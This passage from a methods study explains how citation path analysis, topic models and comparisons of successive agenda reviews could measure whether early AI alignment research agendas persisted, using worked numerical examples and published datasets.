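Hummon and Doreian tested the idea on the history of DNA research. They used 40 milestone events that Garfield and colleagues had taken from a popular history by Isaac Asimov and linked by citation. The main path had ten events, running from Miescher's discovery of nucleic acid through Avery's 1944 experiments and Watson and Crick's 1953 model to work on the genetic code in 1961–62. Three ways of counting produced the same path. Hummon and Doreian also traced a path from each of the 31 events that had later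 citations, and all but four of these paths joined the main one.

They also drew support from an index by Garfield's team, whose seven highest-scoring events all lay on the path. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the index also scored events by their links to others. Asimov had already picked the milestones, so the test shows that the method can order 40 important events sensibly, but not that it could find them among thousands of ordinary papers.

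A single path also leaves out a lot. In the six-paper network, D cites both A and B, and the links A→D and B→D have the same count. B is missing from the main path only because C also cites A. In the DNA network, Wilkins's X-ray work was just off the path, although he shared the Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick.

Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, examined the problem in artificial networks and in more than twenty networks built from real data. They found that many other papers were about as important as those on the main path, and that the traditional methods had no advantage over a simpler approach. They recommend keeping every paper that lies on a longest path, meaning one with the most links. In the six-paper network, all five paths have two links, so all six papers are kept. Price and Evans also say that nobody can prove that the method captures how innovation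 spreads, since social and institutional influences don't appear in a citation network. Many published studies support the method, but journals' bias against negative results makes that support harder to interpret.

Main path analysis is sometimes accompanied by a confusingly named measure, the "path-dependent transition." Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms*, looked for these transitions among the 30 most cited papers on fullerenes (cage-like carbon molecules) and the 30 most cited on nanotubes. They compared reference lists using the formula I(q:p) = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of references that an earlier and a later paper give to work i. The result, in bits, is zero if the two lists match and grows as they diverge. A transition occurs when the distance from the earliest paper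 to the latest is greater than the sum of the two steps through a paper in between.

For example, suppose an early paper gives 90% of its references to old work and 10% to new, a middle paper gives 50% to each, and a late paper gives 10% to old work and 90% to new. The direct distance from the early paper to the late one is 2.54 bits. The two steps through the middle paper are 0.74 and 0.53 bits, and their total of 1.27 is less than the direct distance, so the middle paper marks a transition. Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff say that the history before it is "overwritten". Finding such a transition could help date a change in what alignment researchers read. It would not show path dependence in Page's sense, because it involves no comparison with a different early history.

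### Lineage share

An investigator can use the same path counts to measure how much recent work descends from a founding text, without selecting a main path. Of all citation paths that reach recent work, the lineage share is the fraction that start from the founding text. In the six-paper network, three of the five paths start from A and two start from B, so A's lineage share is 60% and B's is 40%.

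Now suppose B is a blog post and D uses an idea from it without citing it. The link B→D disappears, so B no longer connects to anything. The three remaining paths all start from A, and A's lineage share rises from 60% to 100%, even though A and the ideas in D haven't changed.

Such missing links are likely to be common in a field that publishes so much on forums and blogs. An investigator should therefore count hyperlinks in forum posts as citations, and report the lineage share with and without them. This will still miss the influence of unpublished research. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a count of papers published up to 2019, notes that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work.

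The definition is a problem when one founding text cites another, because a path starts only at a paper that cites nothing else in the network. In the example, D has a lineage share of zero because it cites A and B, yet four of the five paths run through it. Likewise, if a 2014 text cites a 2008 text, the definition credits all the later text's descendants to the earlier one. Removing the founding text's own references before counting fixes this, as does reporting the share of paths that pass through the text. Batagelj gives this share directly as the product N⁻ × N⁺ for the paper, divided by the total number of paths. For D this is 2 × 2 ÷ 5, or 80%. These shares can add up to more than 100%, since one path may pass through several founding texts.

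Path counts also give great weight to groups that cite themselves heavily. If each paper in a series of n cites all the earlier ones, the number of paths from the first to the last is 2ⁿ⁻². A series of 12 such papers has 1,024 paths, while a series of 12 papers that each cite only the one before has a single path. If these two series were the whole field, the founder of the first would have a lineage share of 99.9%, even though both founders would have the same number of followers.

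A useful check is the fraction of recent papers that each founding text can reach by any citation path. In the two-series field, each founder reaches one of the two latest papers, or 50%. This measure has the opposite weakness, because almost every early text might score 100% in a densely connected literature. In the original six-paper network, for example, A and B both score 100% because each reaches E and F. If a text scores highly on both measures, self-citation is a less likely explanation, though the result could still depend on many casual citations.

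Merging the versions of a paper can also create citation loops. Suppose a 2016 preprint is revised in 2018 to cite a 2017 paper that cites the preprint. Once the versions are merged, the two papers cite each other, and the number of routes around the loop is infinite. Batagelj found large loops with this cause among the high-energy physics papers on arXiv. He suggests treating the loop as one paper, deleting a link, or adding a separate "preprint" copy of each paper for the others to cite. For a study of early influence, the natural choice is to delete the reference added in 2018, because it could not have affected the 2016 text.

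### What authors mean by a citation

All these measures weight citations equally. But authors cite for many reasons, and some references may be weak evidence of what they have read. In 1975 Moravcsik and Murugesan classed some citations as perfunctory, meaning that the citing work did not really depend on them.

Misprints give a rough idea of how often authors copy references from other papers. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined 4,300 citations to one renowned paper. Of these, 196 contained misprints, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct. There are thousands of ways to get a reference wrong, so two authors would rarely make the same mistake by chance. Most of the repeated errors must have been copied from other people's reference lists.

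The simplest estimate assumes that each distinct misprint came from someone who had consulted the original, which gives 45/196, or 23%. This is too high if some people made new mistakes while copying. It is also too low in one respect, because copied citations make up a larger share of misprinted citations than of citations in general, as Simkin and Roychowdhury explain in *An introduction to the theory of citing*. In *Read before you cite!*, they estimated that overall about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it.

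An older check gave a lower rate of copying. *Theory of citing* (2011) recounts that Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and another work whose title the book had misquoted. According to *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, 34 of them, or 23%, repeated the book's mistake. Broadus could detect only copying from the book itself, and *Theory of citing* suggests that many authors had copied from some other source.

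The 20% figure should not be taken too literally. Misprints show that an author copied the text of a reference, but someone who has read a paper carefully may still paste its details from a colleague's bibliography, much as most researchers now import references from databases. Still, copying is a plausible reason for a famous text to stay famous. Once *Superintelligence* appears in many introductions, later authors can copy the citation without opening the book, and its citation share may hold steady while fewer people use its arguments.

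Reading the sentence around each citation is a better way to judge its purpose. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) did this by machine for 134,127 citations in more than 20,000 language-processing papers from nearly forty years. Its scheme records each citation's function in the citing paper's argument, and separates citations that a reader needs to understand the contribution from those that only position the paper among related work. That scale suggests an investigator could classify the citations in the whole alignment literature, if people checked a sample by hand.

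Four codes are enough for a study of persistence:

| Code | When to use it | Invented example | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on | The authors adopt a method, result, definition or problem, and would have to change the work without it | "We collect comparisons of clips using the 2017 procedure." | A persisting method or problem |
| Uses as motivation | The citation supports the claim that the topic matters, but the work itself does not depend on it | "Because advanced systems may resist shutdown, we study oversight." | A persisting framing |
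| Mentions | The text appears as background or in a list | "Several authors have discussed the risks of AI." | Awareness of the text, possibly second-hand |
| Disputes | The authors reject a claim or method in the text | "We find no support for the 2008 prediction." | Continued attention, without agreement |

A paper may cite the same text for several purposes. Juric and colleagues list *Concrete Problems* among eight general works in a table of surveys, which would count as a mention. They cite it again when they argue that a reinforcement-learning system must avoid catastrophic mistakes while it trains in the real world, which is closer to motivation. The investigator should code each citation separately, then record every purpose found in the paper. Two people should code the same sample independently and report their agreement, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa.

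The codes can change a lineage share considerably. Suppose that D builds on B but only mentions A in its introduction. If the investigator keeps only the "builds on" links, A→D disappears and three paths remain: A–C–E, B–D–E and B–D–F. A's share falls from 60% to 33%. Long chains are especially likely to lose a link. If half of all citations are coded "builds on", and the codes along a chain are independent, only one in eight three-link chains remains intact.

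If coding every citation is too much work, a random sample gives a reasonable estimate of each code's share. With 200 citations to one founding text, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points. Sampling early and late years separately would show whether later papers only mention a text that earlier papers built on. That would be a sign of declining use even if the text's citation share stayed stable.

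### Uncited influence

Some of the most successful ideas attract few citations because everyone knows them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Marx and colleagues explain that a field rapidly absorbs a new idea, textbooks repeat it, and authors stop naming the source. Merton also described the "palimpsestic syndrome", in which authors credit an idea to a more recent writer who had cited the original.

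Mendel's place in the DNA network shows how far a citation record can depart from intellectual history. Historians would agree that genetics mattered to the discovery of DNA's role. But Mendel's work on inheritance in plants connected only to a 1941 paper by Beadle and Tatum, which had no other connections, so both were cut off from the main network. The choice of events may partly explain this, since the network contained only 40, but later researchers could also take Mendel's principles for granted without citing him.

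The two forms of lost credit affect the measures differently. RLHF became a standard training technique after the 2017 paper on human preferences, but a researcher may credit it to a 2022 paper that applied it to language models. This lowers the 2017 paper's citation share but not necessarily its lineage share, because a path still runs back through the 2022 paper if that paper cites the 2017 one. If the researcher cites nobody, neither measure records any influence. Researchers usually name the source of a claim that readers may reject, so the 2017 paper is more likely to lose credit than a text whose ideas remained controversial.

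An investigator can estimate how often an early text goes uncredited by searching for papers that use an idea closely tied to it and checking how many cite it. Suppose that 80 papers use the idea in one year and 60 of them cite the text, while 600 use it seven years later and 90 cite the text. Citations have risen by half, but use of the idea has risen more than sevenfold, so the share of these papers that cite the text has dropped from 75% to 15%. It is hard to find an idea that could only have come from one text, and a distinctive phrase is the safest choice. Researchers who use a more general idea, such as the difficulty of specifying goals, may have reached it independently or met it elsewhere, and only they could say which.

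### Citation data on alignment's founding texts

Nobody appears to have published a full study tracing recent alignment papers and forum posts back to any of the six candidate texts, though existing studies cover parts of this lineage.

Juric and colleagues searched three databases for work in 11 areas, including value alignment, reward hacking and interruptibility, and adjusted their queries until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015, with interpretability contributing most. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growth since 2016 in the papers it reviewed, and maps the terms that occur together in their titles and abstracts. Both count papers by date and topic, so they show when the field grew but not which early works the new papers drew on.

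Toner and Acharya come closer by naming the most cited works in each of their three research areas and in the mixed cluster on AI risk. In the mixed cluster, Kurzweil's book came first, *Concrete Problems* second, *Superintelligence* third, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) fourth. *Mind Children* is best known for the observation that abstract thought is easier for machines than perception or movement. Toner and Acharya think many authors cited it only to refer to this paradox. If so, its high rank shows how mentions can make an old work look like an active influence.

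The most cited works in the three technical areas came from machine learning and robotics. In robustness, the most cited were two papers from 2014 and 2015 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In interpretability, it was a 2014 paper on visualising what happens inside image-recognition networks. In reward learning, it was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, followed by papers from 2004 and 2000 on inferring a reward function from behaviour. None of these works is among the six candidates.

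These lists fit the view that much technical safety research has roots outside the early alignment community, but they are a weak test of it. Each list covers only works in that area's own clusters and leaves out everything in the mixed cluster, so robustness papers could have cited *Concrete Problems* often without it appearing in the robustness list. The counts also seem to include citations from the wider literature, since the 2015 adversarial-examples paper had more than 6,000 citations, while its research area contained 6,154 papers across three clusters.

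The more recent *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) studies how human values are understood in alignment papers, using four it calls "canonical". Its authors chose these using their own judgement and a threshold of 1,000 Google Scholar citations. One is the 2017 paper on human preferences, the latest of the six founding texts. The other three, from 2021 and 2022, are about training language assistants to be helpful, avoid harm or follow instructions. This suggests that the 2017 text remains prominent in work on value alignment. It does not show that the older five have faded, since the authors could have left out papers that met the threshold.

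It is easier to find claims that alignment research descends from early texts than measurements of that descent. Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety originates with philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that *Concrete Problems* turned their concerns into a technical agenda. They connect its problem of negative side effects with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips, and reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking. This may be a fair account of the ideas, but similar ideas could also have reached the 2016 paper from engineering practice or reinforcement learning, and Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data are not enough to distinguish these origins. Coding each citation in *Concrete Problems* by purpose would be a reasonable first step.

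## Following topics through the literature over time

A paper can continue an agenda without citing any of its early texts, but the paper's wording still shows its subject. Researchers can therefore group papers by their wording and track whether each group grows or shrinks.

Researchers commonly use three methods. Latent Dirichlet allocation finds topics from word counts, clustering of text embeddings groups documents with similar meanings, and a language model can sort papers into categories the investigator has already defined.

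### Latent Dirichlet allocation

In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a list of words, each with a probability. *Modeling Science* (Blei, 2008) gives examples from the journal *Science*. The most probable words in one topic include "human", "genome" and "dna", and those in another include "disease", "host" and "bacteria". The software produces only the lists, and people add names such as "genetics".

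The method assumes a simple story about how each document came to be written. Blei and Lafferty (2006), in *Dynamic Topic Models*, set it out as follows:

1. Choose the document's mix of topics, such as 50% topic 1, 40% topic 2 and 10% topic 3.
2. For each word, pick a topic at random according to that mix, then pick a word at random from that topic's list.

Nobody writes this way, and the model ignores word order. Software can still use it to estimate which topics and mixes of topics would have been likely to produce the words in a set of documents.

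Suppose that "reward" has a probability of 1% in topic 1, 5% in topic 2 and zero in topic 3. In a document with the mix above, the chance that any given word is "reward" is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0, or 2.5%. That document is B in this invented example:

| Document | Year | Topic 1: agent, utility, proof | Topic 2: reward, policy, feedback | Topic 3: neuron, feature, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
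| A | 2015 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 2015 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 2025 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 2025 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Average | 2015 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Average | 2025 | 15% | 35% | 50% |

Topic 1 falls from 65% to 15%. If the investigator had assigned each document only to its largest topic, topic 1 would have fallen from two documents to none, even though C and D still contain some of it. LDA therefore suits long documents that combine several lines of work.

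The basic version uses the same word lists for every year. Blei and Lafferty's dynamic topic model lets the lists drift, using the rule

βₜ | βₜ₋₁ ~ N(βₜ₋₁, σ²I),

where βₜ is a set of scores for one topic in year t, with one score per word. Each score is last year's plus a random change of typical size σ. To turn scores into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides by their total, so a rare word whose score rises by 0.7 becomes about twice as likely.

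Blei and Lafferty fitted 20 such topics to 30,000 articles from *Science*, spread evenly over 1881–1999. Their model predicted the next year's articles better than two models with fixed word lists. The model suits subjects whose vocabulary changes gradually. They give the example of neuroscience, which looked very different in 1903 and 1991. Even so, an early article on "The Brain of Professor Laborde" may belong to the same line of work as a modern one on how the brain maps movement.

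The dynamic model has a serious drawback for a study of persistence because it assumes a fixed number of topics, each of which develops from its own earlier version. No topic can appear or die, so every topic has a survival rate of 100%. Blei and Lafferty thought that modelling the appearance and disappearance of topics was perhaps the most promising extension of their work. Without that extension, an investigator can learn something from a topic's share but not from its survival.

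### A precedent from computational linguistics

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, used LDA to trace topics in about 12,500 computational linguistics papers from 1978 to 2006. They took from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn the idea that a new paradigm brings a new vocabulary. They wanted to detect abrupt shifts, so they decided against the dynamic model, which penalises large changes from one year to the next. Instead, they fitted one set of topics to all the years together and averaged each topic's share over each year's papers, as in the table above.

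When word lists stay fixed, an agenda that changes its vocabulary may be split into an old topic that disappears and a new one that seems unrelated to it. The dynamic model has the opposite bias, so running both models would show whether a result depends on the choice of model.

The procedure also relied on the researchers' judgement, although it is called "unsupervised". From a first run of 100 topics, Hall and colleagues kept the 36 they found relevant. They picked seed words for ten more that they thought were missing, then used all 46 to guide a second run. An investigator who did the same for alignment would probably seed the founding texts' topics, and should report this, because seeding a topic makes the model more likely to find it.

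Hall and colleagues found that probabilistic methods rose from 1988 and that research on semantics, the study of meaning, declined sharply until 2001. Three of their checks would be useful in a study of alignment:

- Two semantics topics had collapsed, but researchers might simply have moved to neighbouring ones. Hall and colleagues added these two to seven related topics, and the combined share also fell steeply before levelling off.
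- Speech recognition showed a large spike in 1989–1994. Those were exactly the years when the collection included a workshop series with many speech papers, so the spike came from the corpus and not from a change of interest in the field.
- To see how probabilistic methods had arrived, they looked at ten papers from 1988 that were strongly associated with the new topics. Six were about speech or had authors who had already published on it, which suggests that speech researchers brought the methods with them.

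Their results for machine translation show why a topic is not the same as an agenda. An older translation topic gave way to a statistical one as the method changed, but adding the two curves together shows how much work continued on the problem of translation. Curves could be added in the same way to measure work on specifying human goals, where researchers have also changed methods.

### Clustering by meaning, and the five clusters of 2022

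Word counts can separate two papers that make the same point in different terms. Text embeddings reduce this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes a widely used tool that computes embeddings, clusters them and picks out the words typical of each cluster. *Discovering Mental Health Research Topics with Topic Modeling* (2023) describes following clusters over time by recalculating the word frequencies for each period.

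Clustering suits short texts such as abstracts, and fields where authors use many words for the same thing, but it isn't reliably better than LDA. Researchers often compare the two by topic coherence, a score for how well a topic's top words belong together. On Arabic language-processing papers, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) reports a coherence of 0.772 for BERTopic and 0.028 for LDA. On 6,520 articles about bias in AI, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) reports 0.02 for BERTopic and 0.36 for LDA. An investigator therefore has to try both on the corpus being studied and read some of the documents in each topic.

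Kirchner and colleagues clustered Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers from before ChatGPT's release. They computed a 768-number embedding from each document's title and abstract, or from the first two to five paragraphs of a forum post without an abstract. They then grouped the documents with k-means, which divides them into k groups so that each document is as close as possible to the centre of its group. They chose five groups after comparing how much distance remained within the groups for different values of k.

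After forming the clusters, Kirchner and colleagues looked at who had published most in each one, proposed a label, and checked it against the cluster's most common words.

| Cluster | Documents | Subject | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning human preferences and preventing AI from acting against them | Forum |
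| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Managing the transition to advanced AI | Forum |

The sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of forum posts and alignment papers Kirchner and colleagues say they collected. They don't explain the difference, so the sizes are best treated as approximate.

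The labels are even less firm, since the same team's appendix gives four of the clusters other names: "agent foundations", "value learning", "language modeling" and "reinforcement learning". "Tool alignment" and "language modeling", for example, refer to the same 593 documents. But in a comparison with a later map, "tool alignment" might look like an agenda that had died out by 2026, while "language modeling" would look like one that had taken over the field.

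Kirchner and colleagues describe alignment foundations as the field's historical origin. The topic was also the work of relatively few people. The document counts of its five most prolific authors add up to 444, or at most 45% of the cluster, since they may have written some together. For tool alignment, the equivalent figure is at most 13%. If two or three of the leading foundations writers had stopped posting, the topic would have shrunk sharply even if everyone else had continued. Counting each topic's distinct authors as well as its documents each year would show whether this happened.

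The clusters held up when Kirchner and colleagues added the thousands of extra arXiv papers that their classifier had found. But they warn that documents in a cluster need not share a method or an agenda. Their embedding model, SPECTER, was also trained partly on citations between papers, so agreement between these clusters and a citation network would not be independent evidence. They also noticed that a document's position partly reflected its date, which means early and late work on the same problem could fall in different clusters.

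### Fixed categories, shares and counts

Classification by a language model is well suited to studying agendas that the investigator can already name. The definitions stay the same from year to year, and readers can inspect them. Silva used this method to divide the confirmed safety papers from ten conferences into 19 subdomains, arranged in seven groups. A second model classified a sample of the papers and chose the same group 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83.

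Silva reports the results for each year as shares of safety papers. Multiplying the shares by the yearly totals gives the approximate number of papers, and dividing by all the papers that the conferences accepted gives a third measure:

| Group | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 | Share of all papers, 2020 | Share of all papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
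| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 | 0.27% | 2.07% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling (three groups) | 18% | 60% | 6 | 770 | 0.09% | 3.8% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| All safety papers | 100% | 100% | 34 | 1,282 | 0.5% | 6.4% |

The number of agent foundations papers rose from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but the topic would have needed about 226 papers in 2025 to keep its 2020 share of safety papers. Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared", which is true of its share. That share fell because other work grew, not because researchers abandoned the topic.

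Agent foundations also grew more slowly than the conferences, which accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Its share of all their papers therefore fell by about half. A topic's paper count, its share of safety papers and its share of all papers measure different things, so anyone who claims that a topic "declined" should specify which one they mean.

The difference is larger for interpretability. The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, and their share of all accepted papers grew more than sevenfold. Their share of safety papers still fell by 23 percentage points, because work on attacking and constraining language models grew even faster. The drop is therefore not evidence that researchers were losing interest.

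The 2020 shares are imprecise because that year had only 34 safety papers, so each one accounted for almost three percentage points. Silva marks years with fewer than 50 as unstable. If the classifier wrongly counted two of the six papers it labeled agent foundations, the topic's true share was 11.8% instead of 17.6%. Treating the 34 papers as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 34% for 2020, compared with 0.3% to 1.2% for 2025. The topic's share of safety papers almost certainly fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

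The counts also leave out the forum, which was the main source for the alignment foundations cluster. Until someone classifies each year's forum posts with the same definitions, Silva's figures are only weak evidence about what happened to MIRI's 2014 agenda.

It would also help to know how often small topics lose share in AI research generally. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts 150 topics into rising, stable and declining groups. Inequality between the topics' shares fell until about 2012 and has since increased, which the paper tentatively attributes to the dominance of deep learning. A shrinking share may therefore be usual for a small topic in this period. The fairest comparison for agent foundations would be with other theoretical topics that had about six papers in 2020.

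### Settings that change the answer

The number of topics affects whether an agenda seems to survive. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) notes that LDA is sensitive to this number and to other initial settings. With five clusters, decision theory and logical uncertainty, both part of MIRI's 2014 agenda, would probably share a cluster. With 50, they might separate, and one could fade while the other grew. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of five was partly subjective. To address this, an investigator can repeat the analysis with, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 topics and report whether the conclusion changes. If an agenda is split across several topics, the investigator can add them together, as Hall and colleagues did for semantics.

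Results can also vary between runs with identical settings, because many of these algorithms start from random values. To measure this variation, the investigator can run the model several times and compare the documents in matching topics. If a topic has 100 documents in one run and 90 in another, with 76 in common, the overlap is 76 out of the 114 documents that appear in either run, or 67%. If the overlap is low, a change in the topic from one year to the next may be noise.

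*Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) reports that the topics language models produce are also unstable, though people prefer them. Silva ran the classifier at a temperature of 1.0, so the same paper could receive different labels on different runs. Classifying a sample of papers three or four times would show how often this happens.

Saving a trained model and reusing it for later papers keeps the labels consistent. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) does this for language-processing research, and finds that 39 of 70 topics, containing 62% of the papers, were about equally common in the two periods compared. The study also moved papers that fitted no topic into the nearest one. This was reasonable for checking that the two periods were comparable, but it would be a mistake in a study of persistence, because papers on a new agenda are likely to fit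 none of the old topics at first. The investigator should keep such papers separate and read them.

This problem is worse with a fixed list. Every confirmed safety paper had to go into one of Silva's 19 subdomains, which reflect agendas published in 2025, so papers from any agenda that had been abandoned by then are spread among the agendas that remained. A fixed list can also include categories that are barely used. Across all six years, Silva found two papers on AI control, three on model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave) and one on biological risk. Drawing the list from both early and recent agendas, and adding a "none of these" option, would reduce the bias.

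A language model could then propose its own labels for the papers marked "none of these", but letting it label the whole corpus this way can produce too many topics. The system in *Paper Espresso* (2026) gave 13,388 papers an average of about three labels each, which produced 6,673 different topics, with between 19 and 408 new ones every month. A survival rate calculated from such labels would be very low, though much of the apparent turnover would probably come from small differences in wording. The system also merges its labels into 15 to 20 larger topics a month, and a persistence study would need a similar step before calculating survival rates.

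### Changes of vocabulary

A rising curve for the word "alignment" could combine several subjects, only some of which continue early work. In Hall and colleagues' topic on statistical machine translation, "alignment" was among the ten most frequent words and meant matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. By 2025, "preference alignment" accounted for more than 200 papers a year, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). That term usually means adjusting a language model to produce answers that people prefer, which is a narrower problem than the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky described.

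A whole topic can also change while its name stays the same. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 138 reinforcement-learning papers at five conferences in 2017 and about 1,202 in 2025. It suggests that some of the later growth came from RLHF and from work on reasoning in language models. It also warns that a growing topic may contain declining subtopics, because new work has replaced old. The choice of corpus matters too. Terms from safe reinforcement learning are prominent in the papers that *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed, but Silva's definitions exclude some of that work from safety.

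The opposite error occurs when an old idea gets a new name, as when reviewers relabelled prosaic alignment. *keeping words in topic models* points out that graphs of topics share many of the weaknesses of graphs of single words, but these are easier to see when the graph shows a word. Readers will naturally wonder whether people started calling the idea something else if a line is labelled "prosaic alignment", but not if it is labelled "topic 14".

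How much this matters depends on how the topics are used. *Words Alone* observes that a misfiled document does little harm when someone is browsing a library, since the reader can skip it. A historian who draws conclusions from the topics has no such protection. If a model files the later half of an agenda under a new topic, the historian will wrongly report that the agenda ended.

### Checking a suspected renaming by hand

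A topic model can suggest that an agenda has changed its name, but someone has to read the papers to find out. Suppose that one topic, whose papers speak of "reward modelling", falls from 50 papers a year to 10, while another, whose papers speak of "preference optimisation", rises from none to 400. The investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 40 papers at random from the old topic before its decline and 40 from the new topic after its rise. For comparison, draw 40 from an unrelated topic in the same later years.
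2. Use the old papers to write a short description of their problem, their method and their stated purpose.
3. Remove authors, dates and titles from the 80 later papers, and replace both names with a neutral phrase such as "the technique".
4. Ask two people to read the later papers in random order, without discussing them. For each paper, they record separately whether the problem, the method and the purpose match the description.
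5. Measure their agreement, settle the differences, and compare the new topic with the unrelated one.

The readers can't be completely blind to a paper's date, because any mention of a recent language model reveals it. The unrelated papers give some protection, since they contain the same clues.

Suppose the problem matches in 30 of the 40 papers from the new topic (75%) and in 8 of the 40 unrelated ones (20%). The 20% match rate suggests the description is loose enough to fit some papers by accident. If the readers accept unrelated papers in the new topic at the same rate, and recognise every paper that continues the old problem, then the true share of continuing papers, s, satisfies 0.75 = s + 0.20 × (1 − s), so s is 69%. About 275 of the 400 papers in the new topic then continue the old problem. With the 10 that still use the old name, the total is 285, so the work grew almost sixfold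 from 50 papers, although the topic model showed an 80% fall.

With only 40 papers, the 75% could plausibly be anything from 60% to 86%. That is enough to reject the idea that work on the problem died out, but estimating its growth precisely would take a larger sample.

New papers may match the old ones on problem, method or purpose without matching on all three. If 75% of the new papers use the old method but only 25% share its purpose, the method persisted, but most of the papers using it have a different purpose. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes a similar pattern for RLHF. If the problem matches but the method does not, the investigator should check whether the new papers cite the old ones, directly or through other papers. If they don't, the later authors may have arrived at the problem independently.

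## Comparing successive reviews of alignment agendas

When two papers use different vocabularies, someone has to read both to tell whether they belong to the same agenda. In an agenda review, people who follow the field make that judgement for all of its active agendas at once. Comparing two reviews should therefore show which agendas survived, although some of the differences come from changes in the reviewers' sources, headings and criteria rather than in the research.

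### The available reviews

A writer known as Larks published an early series of reviews, the yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks wrote mainly to help donors choose between organisations, and the series had ended by 2023.

Thomas and Eli wrote their 2022 overview because they could not find a good source on who was doing what in technical alignment, and why. It took them about 75 hours. Thomas wrote most of it during a training programme, where his mentor was John Wentworth, whose work the overview covers. They admitted to knowing little about alignment research in universities. Most of the 24 rows in their summary table are for organisations, university groups or individual researchers. The table is therefore an awkward starting point for measuring survival, because an organisation can outlive its agenda, as MIRI did.

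The most useful series is the "shallow review" of technical AI safety, which the research consultancy Arb Research produced for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Every edition uses the research agenda as its unit. The 2023 edition was an index for people wondering what had happened to an idea they had heard about at a conference. An agenda qualified if the lead compiler had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it.

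Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and three pseudonymous colleagues compiled *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. They began with the previous year's list and spent about an hour on each entry. They also searched arXiv and conference papers, and read the 100 Alignment Forum posts that ranked highest for readers' votes and novelty. They included agendas based on "vibes", meaning whether an agenda seemed relevant to them.

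For the 2025 edition, Arb Research spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas. According to the *Methodology* page, software collected more than 3,000 links, a language model filtered them and assigned them to agendas, and the team went through the results by hand. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The 2024 and 2025 editions both came out in December, so an edition for 2026 would not be due yet.

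Researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research, partly to guide funding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the result of the second meeting, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report covers what researchers should work on rather than what they are working on, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate. Agent foundations, for example, appears in none of its main headings, although Arb Research found ten outputs on that subject in 2025.

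The Consensus can still show whether a problem remains a priority. The 2025 report had three areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. All three remain in the 2026 report, which adds a fourth, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse. Casper and Mindermann say they "elevated" resilience to a separate area, which suggests that the earlier report already covered some of it. Comparing only the headings would therefore make resilience look newer than it is.

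### How to build a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one review to those of another. It needs rules that the investigator has written down beforehand, because many matches are debatable:

1. Copy every entry from both reviews into a spreadsheet, with its name, description, people, organisations and outputs. Combine entries that appear twice in one edition. The 2023 edition, for instance, has activation engineering under both interpretability and model editing.
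2. For each old entry, search the whole of the later review for the same name, problem or people. The matching entry may be in a different section.
3. Give each old entry one of the six codes below.
4. For every entry coded as unlisted, look for papers and posts from the later period, and ask someone who worked on the agenda whether it is still active.
5. Have two people code the entries independently and report their agreement.
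6. Calculate the survival rate under a strict rule and a loose one.

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Continued | The later review has the same agenda under the same name |
| Renamed | The name has changed, but the description or the people match |
| Merged | The later review combines the agenda with at least one other |
| Split | The later review divides the agenda, or its people, between several entries |
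| Inactive | The reviewers or the researchers say that work has stopped |
| Unlisted | The agenda is missing, and there is no evidence that work has stopped |

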